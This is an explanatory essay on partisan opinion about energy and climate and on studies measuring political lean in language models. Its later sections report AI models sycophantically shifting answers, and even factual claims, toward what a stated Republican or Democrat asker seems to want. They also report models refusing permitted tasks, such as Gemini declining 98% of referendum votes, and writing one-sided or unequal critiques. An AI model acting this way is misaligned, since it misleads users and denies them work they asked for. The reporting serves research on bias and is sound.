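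Opinion on wind and solar has moved the most. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to put renewables ahead of oil, coal and gas fell from 65% in 2020 to 28% in March 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). The share of Democrats who did fell slightly, to 83%. The parties have moved together on nuclear power, and the share of Democrats who want more emphasis on it has risen 10 points since 2021.

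Republicans' beliefs about the technology changed along with their preferences. The share who think solar power is better for the environment than most other sources fell by 14 points in five years. 44% of Republicans say wind power costs consumers more than other sources, while 48% of Democrats say it costs less. Neither belief is plainly wrong. EIA's levelized costs for onshore wind and gas are almost equal without the repealed carbon rule, and levelized cost isn't the same as a household bill.

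It is hard to tell why Republicans changed their minds. Climate Advocacy Lab, which supports climate campaigners, thinks voters probably followed Donald Trump's lead. That would fit the timing, but it can't fully explain the change. MarketBeat's *Support for solar energy and offshore wind falls among Democrats and independents* reports that a June 2025 AP-NORC poll found support for green energy incentives falling in those groups too. Among all adults, support for expanding offshore wind fell from 59% in 2022 to 44%. Energy prices, subsidies and the number of wind farms also changed over those years, and surveys alone can't separate these influences.

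Support for carbon taxes depends on who appears to pay. In a September 2025 survey by AP-NORC (2025), 56% of Americans supported taxing companies for the carbon they emit, but only 38% would accept a fee that raised their own household's energy costs by $1 a month. Companies usually pass on at least part of such a tax in their prices, so households would usually pay something under either policy. Americans also divide sharply by party over a carbon tax that redistributes money. In a survey of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries, 75% of Biden voters and 26% of Trump voters supported a carbon tax that pays cash to people with smaller carbon footprints, according to The Daily Climate's *Global support grows for carbon tax that also reduces poverty*.

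Voters in both parties support a different kind of carbon charge. Republican senators have proposed a fee on imports based on the pollution from making them, which would fall on producers in countries such as China. When Yale and George Mason University described the bill to registered voters, only 2% had already heard much about it. Support then ranged from 69% among conservative Republicans to 87% among liberal Democrats.

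Other items barely divide the parties. In Yale and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 85% of conservative Republicans and 95% of liberal Democrats backed federal money to help farmers store more carbon in soil. Only 29% of conservative Republicans wanted a solar farm in their area, but 84% supported state laws letting residents plug small solar panels into their homes, so their dislike of solar farms can't be only a dislike of the technology. A plug-in law gives households more freedom, while a solar farm is a large development that somebody else builds on local land.

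### Nuclear power in Germany

Nuclear power is the least partisan energy source in the United States, but it has long been one of the most partisan in Germany. The Green party grew partly out of the anti-nuclear protests of the 1970s, and in 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed the first law to phase out reactors. Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011.

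Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In a poll that month by infratest dimap for the broadcaster ARD, 59% of Germans called the decision wrong and 34% called it right. More than eight in ten Green supporters thought it was right, while about eight in ten supporters of Angela Merkel's CDU/CSU bloc thought it was wrong. That divide is far wider than the one American pollsters find between Democrats and Republicans. Reactors work the same way in both countries, so the technology can't explain the difference. A sentence such as "nuclear power has very low emissions" may sound more partisan in Germany than in the United States.

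### Whether knowledge narrows the gap

*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people reject climate science because they don't understand it. The study's 1,540 American adults rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved 14 mathematical word problems.

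People who scored higher on science literacy and skill with numbers were very slightly less worried, whereas they should have been more worried if ignorance were the problem. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for skill with numbers, where 0 means no relation.

Values mattered far more than knowledge and skill. The researchers measured whether people preferred a hierarchical society that leaves individuals alone or an equal one that looks after its members. Hierarchical individualists, who preferred the first, rated the climate risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians, who preferred the second, rated it at 7.4. Concern rose slightly with knowledge and skill among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among the individualists (−0.12), so the gap was widest among people with the most knowledge and skill. The gap over the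 risks of nuclear power also widened as knowledge and skill increased.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social consequences of holding a belief. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can affect how friends and colleagues treat that person. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming may be shunned, as may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. On this account, people unconsciously favour evidence that keeps them in good standing with their group, and those who reason well are better at finding such evidence or explaining the rest away. Psychologists call this identity-protective reasoning. It is a kind of motivated reasoning, in which what a person would like to conclude steers how they reason.

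The correlations are small. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern, so the main finding is that knowledge made little difference, and the widening is a modest addition. The study also measured each person only once, so it couldn't establish cause. The researchers called their explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found a similar pattern on other topics in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*. They used the General Social Survey, a large, nationally representative US survey, to compare people's beliefs on six scientific issues with their highest degree, the science courses they had taken and their knowledge of general science. People with more education and knowledge were further apart along political or religious lines on stem cell research, the big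 bang, evolution and climate change. There was little such division on nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Genetically modified food is controversial too, but not along party lines, so knowledge seems to go with polarization only where the parties or churches have already taken sides. Fischhoff told Carnegie Mellon University that he could only speculate about the causes. Educated people may know better which answer their group expects, or may feel more confident defending it.

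In Pew's 2026 survey, the partisan gap on climate was also wider among people with more education, mainly because Democrats' answers varied with education. Among Democrats, 63% of those with no more than a high school diploma said warming was mostly caused by humans, compared with 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, the share was about one in five at every level of education. However, Republicans with more education were more likely to name another cause. Among those with a postgraduate degree, 48% attributed warming to natural patterns, compared with 29% of the least educated.

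### The case against motivated reasoning

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand object that patterns like these needn't involve motivated reasoning. People who reason sensibly can reach different conclusions from the same evidence if they start from different beliefs or trust different sources.

In an invented case, a study concludes that wind power raises household bills. Before seeing it, Anna is 90% sure that wind lowers bills, and Ben is 90% sure that it raises them. Both start by giving the study a 50% chance of being sound. They also agree that a sound study is right 90% of the time and an unsound one half the time.

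By the ordinary rules of probability, Anna should now think there is only a 26% chance that the study is sound, because its result would be surprising if she is right about wind. Ben should put the chance at 62%. An experimenter who asked them to rate the study would see each favouring their own side, even though both want only to be right. Yet both should also move towards the study's conclusion, with Anna's confidence that wind raises bills going up from 10% to 21% and Ben's from 90% to 95%.

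Many experiments on motivated reasoning measure only how people rate evidence. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured Americans' beliefs about whether partisan political claims were true, before and after giving them imperfect but informative clues. They then compared each person's new belief with the one implied by probability theory. Participants also took a short test of analytic thinking, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Those who scored higher ended up with beliefs closer to the ones implied by probability theory. Kahan's account predicts that the best thinkers would stray furthest in their own party's favour, but there was little sign of this.

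This result weakens the claim that clever people use their reasoning skills to protect their politics. Identity may still play a part, because the experiment told participants how reliable the clues were, whereas in ordinary life people have to judge for themselves how reliable a newspaper is. Politics can also shape people's starting beliefs. If Ben picked his news sources for their politics, sensible reasoning will carry that bias into his later beliefs.

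The two accounts imply partly different ways to answer. If people are protecting an identity, an assistant should avoid making a fact feel like a defeat for their group. If they are reasoning from different beliefs and sources, it should give good evidence and explain why that evidence deserves trust. An assistant can do both, and treating the user as stupid doesn't help on either account.

### Disliked remedies and party labels

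People may also deny that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in a 2014 paper of that name. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed remedy. Some read about government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and others about a free-market approach built on American green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

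Liberals did the same thing when the subject was crime. When the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control played down how common break-ins were. This suggests that the climate result has more to do with the proposed remedy than with anything peculiar to conservatives.

Which remedy for warming is best has no logical bearing on how much warming there will be. But Tappin's objection could apply here too. A conservative reader may have learned that people who call for new taxes tend to exaggerate, and so may trust the temperature figure less. On either reading, putting a remedy next to a fact can change whether people believe the fact.

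People's support for a climate policy depends partly on which party they think backs it. Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman, in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018), found in national surveys from 2014 and 2016 that most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats. They then showed people climate policies and varied which party was said to support them. Democrats and Republicans both preferred policies they were told their own party backed. This held for cap-and-trade, a market in emission permits that Americans associate with liberals, and for a carbon tax that returns its revenue to the public, an idea with conservative roots. Both sides also exaggerated how much Democrats and Republicans disagreed.

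Following a party label can be reasonable. Few voters have time to study the design of a permit market, and a party's support is a fair clue to whether a policy suits people who share the party's values. The clue is unreliable when the parties have swapped positions or their leaders are reacting to each other.

A recent example is the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which nearly every country promised to limit warming. In Yale and George Mason's November 2025 survey, 47% of conservative Republicans supported American participation, but only 25% opposed President Trump's decision to leave. At least a fifth of them therefore supported being in the agreement without opposing the decision to leave it. Among liberal Democrats, the two figures were 97% and 96%. This pattern is what one would expect if Trump's name changed what some Republicans thought the question was about, but the survey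 wasn't an experiment, since the same people answered both questions.

### What information achieves

Despite these divisions, evidence can still change people's minds. In a May 2025 survey for Yale and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), 28% of registered voters said they could easily change their minds about global warming, and 35% said they needed more information to form a firm opinion. In experiments, information usually changes beliefs a little, and the change often doesn't last.

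Researchers have often tested the message that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested it on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). People's estimates of how far scientists agree became more accurate by almost half a standard deviation, a substantial change for one short message. Their own beliefs about climate change shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and their support for public action didn't directly change. The message worked better on people who had underestimated the consensus, including those on the right and those with less trust in climate scientists. This is evidence against the idea that such people automatically resist unwelcome facts.

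Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues compared 11 approaches in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The most effective approach depended on what the researchers measured. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives raised belief in it by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%. Messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased the sharing of climate information the most, by 12.1%. When people had to do tedious work to get real trees planted, no approach made them do more of it, and several made them do less.

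The effects were especially weak among people who were already sceptical. Even the best approaches moved belief and policy support by less than three per cent, so one accurate answer from an assistant is unlikely to change anyone's politics. In experiments, though, discussing climate change with an AI has changed some views.

In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes* (2022), Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood examined how long such effects last. They surveyed the same Americans several times and gave them real articles to read in between. Science coverage immediately made people's beliefs more accurate, including among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused warming. The improvement faded over the following weeks, and reading sceptical opinion pieces afterwards reduced it further. Corrections may therefore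 need repeating, which is easier for an assistant that people consult every week than for an article they read once.

### Which words, sources and remedies signal a side

Some of these signals are single words. Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz, in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), varied one phrase in a national survey. Among Republicans, 44% agreed that "global warming" was happening, while 60% agreed that "climate change" was. About 87% of Democrats agreed with either version. An opinion researcher on a PBS programme suggested that "global warming" makes people think of temperature and then argue about the science. "Climate change" may have become more partisan since then. An assistant can often avoid both phrases by naming the quantity it means, such as the rise in average temperature since 1900.

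The phrase "clean energy" also signals a speaker's views, partly because people disagree about what it includes. In a poll by the centre-left think tank Third Way, 68% of Americans viewed clean energy favourably when it meant sources such as wind and solar, and 76% did when it also included nuclear. Using the phrase for renewables alone implicitly takes a position on nuclear power, so listing the sources is safer.

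The reasons given for adopting a technology can signal a political side even when the facts about it are neutral. Presenting clean technology as an answer to climate change tends to put off voters on the right, according to The Daily Climate's *Public support for renewable energy drops* (2025). An assistant shouldn't hide a heat pump's climate benefits for that reason. But someone who asks only whether a heat pump would lower their heating bill wants a figure for the bill, and opening with a paragraph on climate change would signal the assistant's views, which they hadn't asked about.

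The choice of source matters because trust varies widely. Yale and George Mason University report that in April 2026, 71% of registered voters trusted climate scientists for information about global warming, 63% trusted television weather reporters, 46% trusted national news organisations and only 24% trusted AI chatbots. An assistant therefore has good reason to say where a figure comes from instead of relying on its own authority. Kahan and colleagues also recommend using communicators from varied cultural backgrounds. For a claim about the cost of wind power, an assistant might cite a government agency and a grid operator, if both have published good evidence, rather than an environmental group alone. Adding a weak source just because it belongs to the other camp would make the answer seem fairer but make it less accurate.

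Remedies probably need the most care because of solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed solution. If someone asks whether humans are causing global warming and the assistant says yes and goes straight on to carbon taxes, it ties a well-established finding to one disputed policy, and some readers will reject both. It would be better to state only the finding. If the person then asks what can be done, the assistant can describe several options, such as carbon taxes, regulation, new reactors, research and adapting to a warmer climate, and give the evidence on what each would achieve and cost. It should name the party behind a proposal if the user asks or if the politics affects whether the proposal could pass, but it can do so after describing the proposal.

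## Political lean in language models and how it is measured

An assistant could avoid every loaded phrase about energy and still favour one side, for instance by giving that side's arguments more space or by choosing that side's answer whenever a user wants a yes or no. Researchers test for this lean by asking a model many political questions and scoring the answers. They have to decide what form the answers should take (a ticked box, a paragraph, a vote on a law) and who judges which side they favour. Depending on these decisions, the same model can look left-wing or centrist.

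### Questionnaires

The earliest studies gave models political quizzes written for people. According to Brookings' *The politics of AI*, researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded in January 2023 that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Later studies, covering dozens of models and several countries, have also mostly found a leftward lean.

Many studies of political lean in language models have used the Political Compass, an online test from 2001. People agree or disagree with 62 statements on a four-point scale, and an unpublished formula turns their answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian). Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and studying the resulting scores. They found that only 18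 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social one. Each economic answer therefore has more weight, and changing one from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, on a scale from −10 to 10, compared with 0.47 points for a social answer. The remaining statement, about whether free markets need limits on monopolies, doesn't count towards either score.

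Debevc and colleagues then gave the test to eight open models in 300 variations that changed, for example, the language, the instructions and the order of the options. Most models scored libertarian-left on average, but their scores shifted considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. Letting a model write out its reasoning before choosing an option also changed its score.

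Scores near the centre are the hardest to interpret. In this design, a model that picks at random, or always picks the first option, gets an average score at the exact centre. The smallest models scored near the centre, but Debevc and colleagues warn against calling them moderate, since their answers may have had little to do with the statements.

Voting-advice tools are closer to real politics because the parties have answered the same statements. A German federal agency publishes one, the Wahl-O-Mat, before every major election. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave a handful of open models the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election, which included statements on nuclear power and renewable energy. They measured a model's agreement with a party by averaging this quantity over all the statements:

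1 − |model's answer − party's answer| ÷ 2

Yes counts as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2. If a statement calls for a return to nuclear power, a model that answers "neutral" gets half a point of agreement with the Greens, who oppose the return, and half a point with the far-right AfD, which supports it.

The researchers used these agreement scores to fill an imaginary parliament for each model and calculated how far that parliament was from the centre. A parliament made up entirely of the Left party would score 100% to the left. Every model's parliament was left of centre, by an average of 9% for the smallest models, 14% for medium-sized ones and 22% for the largest. The parliament Germans elected in 2025 is right of centre on the same scale.

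A total score over 38 statements can't show whether a model's answers favor reopening Germany's reactors, because answers that support both nuclear power and rent controls could produce the same total as answers that oppose both. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing 43 models topic by topic, but this method requires the researchers to sort the topics by how polarized they are. They put climate change among the less polarized issues, a surprising choice for the United States, where Pew found a 54-point gap between the parties on whether humans are causing most of the warming.

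### How slanted the answers look to readers

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, objects that quizzes don't resemble the way people use these systems. With Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, he had 24 models from eight companies answer 30 political questions in ordinary prose. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and made 180,126 judgements of their slant.

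*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company advertises its Grok models as unbiased. On average, ratings of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

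The Democrats' judgements are the most persuasive part of this result, because Democrats have little partisan reason to call an answer too left-wing. An example from Harrison helps explain these judgements. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolishing it without mentioning victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime.

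When models were given a short instruction to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and higher in quality. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the improvement was greatest among Republicans. With the instruction, models used words like "complex" and "balance" more often, so some of the improvement may have come from a cautious tone.

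Readers' ratings can't show whether an answer is accurate, and Hall accepts that users may see a false answer as neutral or a true one as slanted. This matters less for the 30 questions, which were mostly about values, but it would matter a great deal for a question about what causes global warming. Hall and his coauthors plan to test questions with clear factual answers, and he suspects even an "I'll just tell you facts" tone could look biased.

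### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions written by researchers. The models had to answer in 30 words, and the Post left personalization off. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The table takes its results from Schorr (2026), *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and its model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

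| Model | Left only (%) | Right only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80 | 3 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 7 | 23 |
| Gab Arya | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 0 | 93 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so one answer would change a model's share by about three percentage points. Arya is a surprising entry because the right-wing platform Gab says it built the model on conservative principles.

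Schorr calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced. Gemini nearly always gave both sides. Grok usually gave only one, but its left-only and right-only answers nearly cancelled out over the whole set. The Decoder notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's own.

Critics objected most to the 30-word limit, which leaves a model room for one argument, or for two that it barely explains. One critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 with the original instructions and got about the same result as the Post. When the critic removed the word limit, the share of left-only answers fell to 62%. It fell to 34% when the critic also removed the other writing instructions, such as the one to write at a ninth-grade level. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same changes lowered the share from 38% to 17% and then to 9%.

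The choice of questions also affected the results. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which counted towards its balance, but many conservatives would also reject the idea. When the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party held the position expected of their side, GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 16%.

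Counting the arguments in an answer can also miss a lean. The Post's method would rate a model as perfectly balanced if it always mentioned both sides, even if it also always recommended the left-wing policy. The critic therefore had two newer AI models check the longer answers for any sign of preference. They found at least a slight preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's. So the word limit explains much of the one-sidedness the Post reported, but GPT-5.5 still seems to lean left when its answers can be longer.

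### Votes on real laws

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year, and the government sends them a booklet about each one. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) uses this system to compare models' questionnaire answers with their votes on actual proposals.

Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice tool, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. They stood clearly to the left in nine of 13 policy areas. Neither energy nor the environment was among the four exceptions, which were security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and media.

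Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals from March 2021 to March 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight usable models. Swiss parties publish a recommendation before each vote, so Barmettler could count how often each model's votes matched each party's recommendations.

The leftward pattern disappeared on the referendums, where five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. The models had been 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but they were 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it would vote, although eight models are too few to rule out a modest connection.

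Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large rejected most of the 48 proposals, voting yes on only three and eight respectively. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and on 94% of those where yes was the conservative choice, so it seems to have been averse to change in general. This can look like a shift to the right, because left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do.

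Energy was one of the subjects of these votes. Barmettler names the climate protection law, approved in June 2023, which sets a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. In two other national votes from the same period, voters narrowly rejected a stricter carbon dioxide law in June 2021 and approved a law to expand renewable electricity in June 2024. Barmettler's results are totals over all the proposals, so they don't show how any model voted on these three. Given its record, Grok probably opposed most of them, but it would have opposed most laws to weaken climate policy too.

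Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but give more cautious answers about a particular bill with costs attached. That is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. Smartvote offered four answers and the referendums only two. Many Smartvote questions are also quite specific, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

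The models may also have memorised the results of the votes. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 98% of them, including 12 of the 13 closest, which is hard to explain by political judgement alone. Barmettler argues that memory can't account for the shift towards the centre, because recalling a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if Die Mitte was on the winning side more often than the left, a model that only recalled the results would look centrist. Models matched the outcome about as often on votes held after their release, which suggests that memory doesn't fully explain the matches, but for some models there were only eight such votes.

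### How the answer changes with the person asking

Most of these tests present a question without saying who is asking it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel tested whether that matters. Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want to hear. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Before some questions they added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" instead. For each question, they checked whether the model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

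They also took 30 of the most partisan questions and had the models say which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Questions answered more like Democrats (%, range across models) | Model expects the asker to want the Democratic answer (%, average) |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77 | 75 |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93 | 87 |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43 | 19 |

One sentence from a conservative moved all six models from the Democratic side to the Republican side. By a finer measure of the distance between answers, this shift was eight times as large as the shift for a progressive.

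Törnberg and Schimmel think the models adapt their answers to a likely asker even when the question comes with no introduction. When they asked models to describe that asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Introducing the asker as a university researcher barely changed the answers, which is what one would expect if the models were already answering as if to a researcher. If this explanation is right, a questionnaire partly measures a model's prediction of what a researcher wants.

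Some of the lopsidedness arises because a model that already answers like a Democrat on three-quarters of the questions can't move much further left. Törnberg and Schimmel accept this, and point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right when the asker was a conservative. They take this as a sign that the models were adapting to the asker. The evidence is weak because there were only six models, and if they all end up in similar places, those that start further left must move further. A model might also treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to play one, in which case the shift would reflect a misunderstanding rather than sycophancy.

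It makes little sense to describe a model's political lean without saying who is asking. All six models gave left-leaning answers to an unidentified asker, but those answers don't show what the models would tell a farmer in Iowa who mentioned voting Republican and then asked whether wind turbines were good for the county. If energy questions follow the same pattern as the other questions, she could get a noticeably different answer from the one a neighbour would get without mentioning politics.

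### The language of the question

The language of a question can also change the answer. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) examined 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including climate change and renewable energy. For each combination of model, language and topic, they asked for ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten neutral ones. They then used a statistical classifier to find where the neutral passages fell between the model's own arguments for and against.

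This method doesn't require anyone to define left and right, because each model generates its own two sides. It can therefore show that a model's version of neutral shifts between languages, but not which party the shift would favor.

The wording of the request had by far the largest influence. Differences between passages on the same topic, from the same model and in the same language, made up 88% of the variation. Of the remaining 12%, language explained about five times as much as the choice of model. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction per language.

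Renewable energy was the topic least affected by language, which explained 2.8% of the variation there, compared with 11.4% for democracy. Neutral passages in English leaned more than the average language towards the case for environmental policies when the topic was climate change, but more towards the case against the energy transition when it was renewable energy. Indonesian showed the reverse: of the 16 languages, it was the furthest towards the case against on climate change and the furthest towards the case for on renewable energy.

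The researchers also used a method from Anthropic to check whether models argue equally well for both sides. An AI judge compared pairs of passages, one for a position and one against, and found 85.5% of the pairs even-handed. Climate change, gender and immigration had the lowest rates, between 60% and 75%, while renewable energy stayed above 82%. Uneven pairs favoured the passage for the position 11.5 times as often as the passage against it. Models also added more caveats to passages against a position, and refused to write them nearly three times as often as passages for it.

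Part of the climate result may come from the way the researchers worded their requests. Two of their five templates put the topic straight after the word for the stance, producing requests such as "Prepare a report opposing climate change". Most people would read that as asking for a report in favour of climate action, the opposite of what the researchers intended. "A report opposing renewable energy" isn't ambiguous, so the renewable energy result is probably more reliable.

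In the Swiss referendum study, the language of the question affected some models' votes much more than others'. GPT-5.4 cast the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral Large did so on only half. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of proposals in German and 94% in Italian. A Swiss voter who asked Llama about an electricity law could therefore get a yes or a no depending on the national language she used.

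### What holds across methods and newer models

The leftward lean on questionnaires is the most consistent result. It appears in American, German and Swiss tests, and in models from American, Chinese and European companies. The size of the lean and the ranking of the models are much less certain.

A model's ranking can depend heavily on the test method, as Gemini's results show. Google's models looked the least slanted to American readers, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides most often in the Washington Post test, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most even-handed model in the language study. Yet on the Political Compass, which forces a choice, Törnberg and Schimmel found that Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with DeepSeek-R1 as the furthest left of their six models. These are different versions, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model can give both sides when it writes freely and still prefer the left-wing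 option when it has to choose one. The free-text results are more relevant to a user who asks an open question about nuclear power, and the forced-choice results are more relevant to one who demands a one-word answer.

In 2025, American readers judged OpenAI's models the most slanted, and the company's models were also the most slanted in the Post's test a year later. DeepSeek's models seemed neutral to those readers, but 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's short answers gave only the left-leaning side.

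Researchers also disagree about how much the wording of a test matters. Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in results and phrasing explained less than 2%. Amayuelas and colleagues found almost the opposite. Format may explain part of the disagreement, since a model choosing from fixed options has less room to vary than one writing an article.

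Newer models don't show a clear trend to the left or right. Exler and colleagues found that Llama 3 leaned slightly further left than Llama 2, by 3 percentage points on their scale. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire, and six moved one way and six the other. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the shift in Washington politics. It is also unclear whether larger models lean further left. Exler and colleagues saw that pattern in a few open models, but Barmettler reports that Peng and colleagues tested many more models and found no link between size and political position.

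## Whether a political lean is an error

A count of left-leaning answers can't show whether any of them is mistaken. When a model says that human activity has caused most of the recent warming, a comparison with American survey data scores the answer as Democratic, although it is correct. Support for abolishing the death penalty is scored the same way, but no evidence could prove that opinion correct. Defenders of the lean tend to think of answers like the one on warming, and critics of answers like the one on the death penalty.

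### Two opposite arguments

The usual defence is that models lean left because the facts do. Step by step, it runs:

1. Developers train models to be accurate.
2. On some questions that divide the parties, the evidence supports the answer that is more common on the left.
3. So an accurate model will give left-leaning answers to those questions.
4. The lean that researchers measure consists mostly of such answers.
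5. So the lean is a sign of accuracy.

The first step is only partly true, since developers also train models to give answers that raters like. The second is true of the cause of warming, but evidence can also count against positions on the left. For example, nuclear power's low death rate counts against the anti-nuclear position of Germany's Greens.

The fourth step is the weakest. Political questionnaires mostly ask about policies, which facts alone can't settle. Facts also don't depend on who asks about them or in what language, but models' political answers can depend on both, according to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* and Amayuelas and colleagues.

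Even answers to factual questions can depend on the user. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on politicized factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Both models gave liberal answers more often to women than to men, and conservative answers more often to older users. The correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who asks it, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

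The opposite argument is shorter:

1. An assistant that serves the whole public should treat the political sides equally.
2. A model with a lean treats them unequally.
3. So any lean is a defect.

This argument uses "equally" in two senses. Treating both sides equally can mean holding their claims to the same standard of evidence, which is reasonable to ask of an assistant. It can also mean agreeing with each side equally often. On the cause of warming, a model could do that only by denying or blurring what scientists have established. That would be false balance, which gives two positions equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one. A model that applies the same standard to both parties will agree more often with whichever is more often right on a topic.

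### Four sources of a lean

A political lean can come from correct facts, wrong facts, selective use of true facts, or values presented as facts. Neither argument distinguishes between these sources. The answers in the table are invented.

| Source of the lean | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | "Human activity has caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century." | The answer matches the research and doesn't change with the user or the language. |
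| Wrong facts | "Nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than gas." | Checks against the research find mistakes, and most of them favour one side. |
| Selection among true facts | "New onshore wind costs $57 per MWh and new nuclear costs $88." | Each statement is true, but the model leaves out more of the facts that help one side, such as wind's need for backup. |
| Values presented as facts | "The country can't afford to wait for new reactors." | People who agree on all the facts still disagree with the statement. |

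A correct fact doesn't become an error because one party likes it. The other three sources of political lean do produce errors, but a fact-checker would catch only the false claim about deaths. Exler and colleagues write that verifying data can catch a made-up fact but not political bias. This applies to the statements about cost and waiting, so researchers need other ways to find those errors.

One way to test for a political lean is to give a model matching requests about two opposed subjects and compare the answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues did this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), asking models to argue for and against each subject in pairs such as socialism and capitalism. When asked to criticize Christianity, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a shorter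 critique of particular laws and movements. A reader who saw only one of these answers might find nothing wrong with it.

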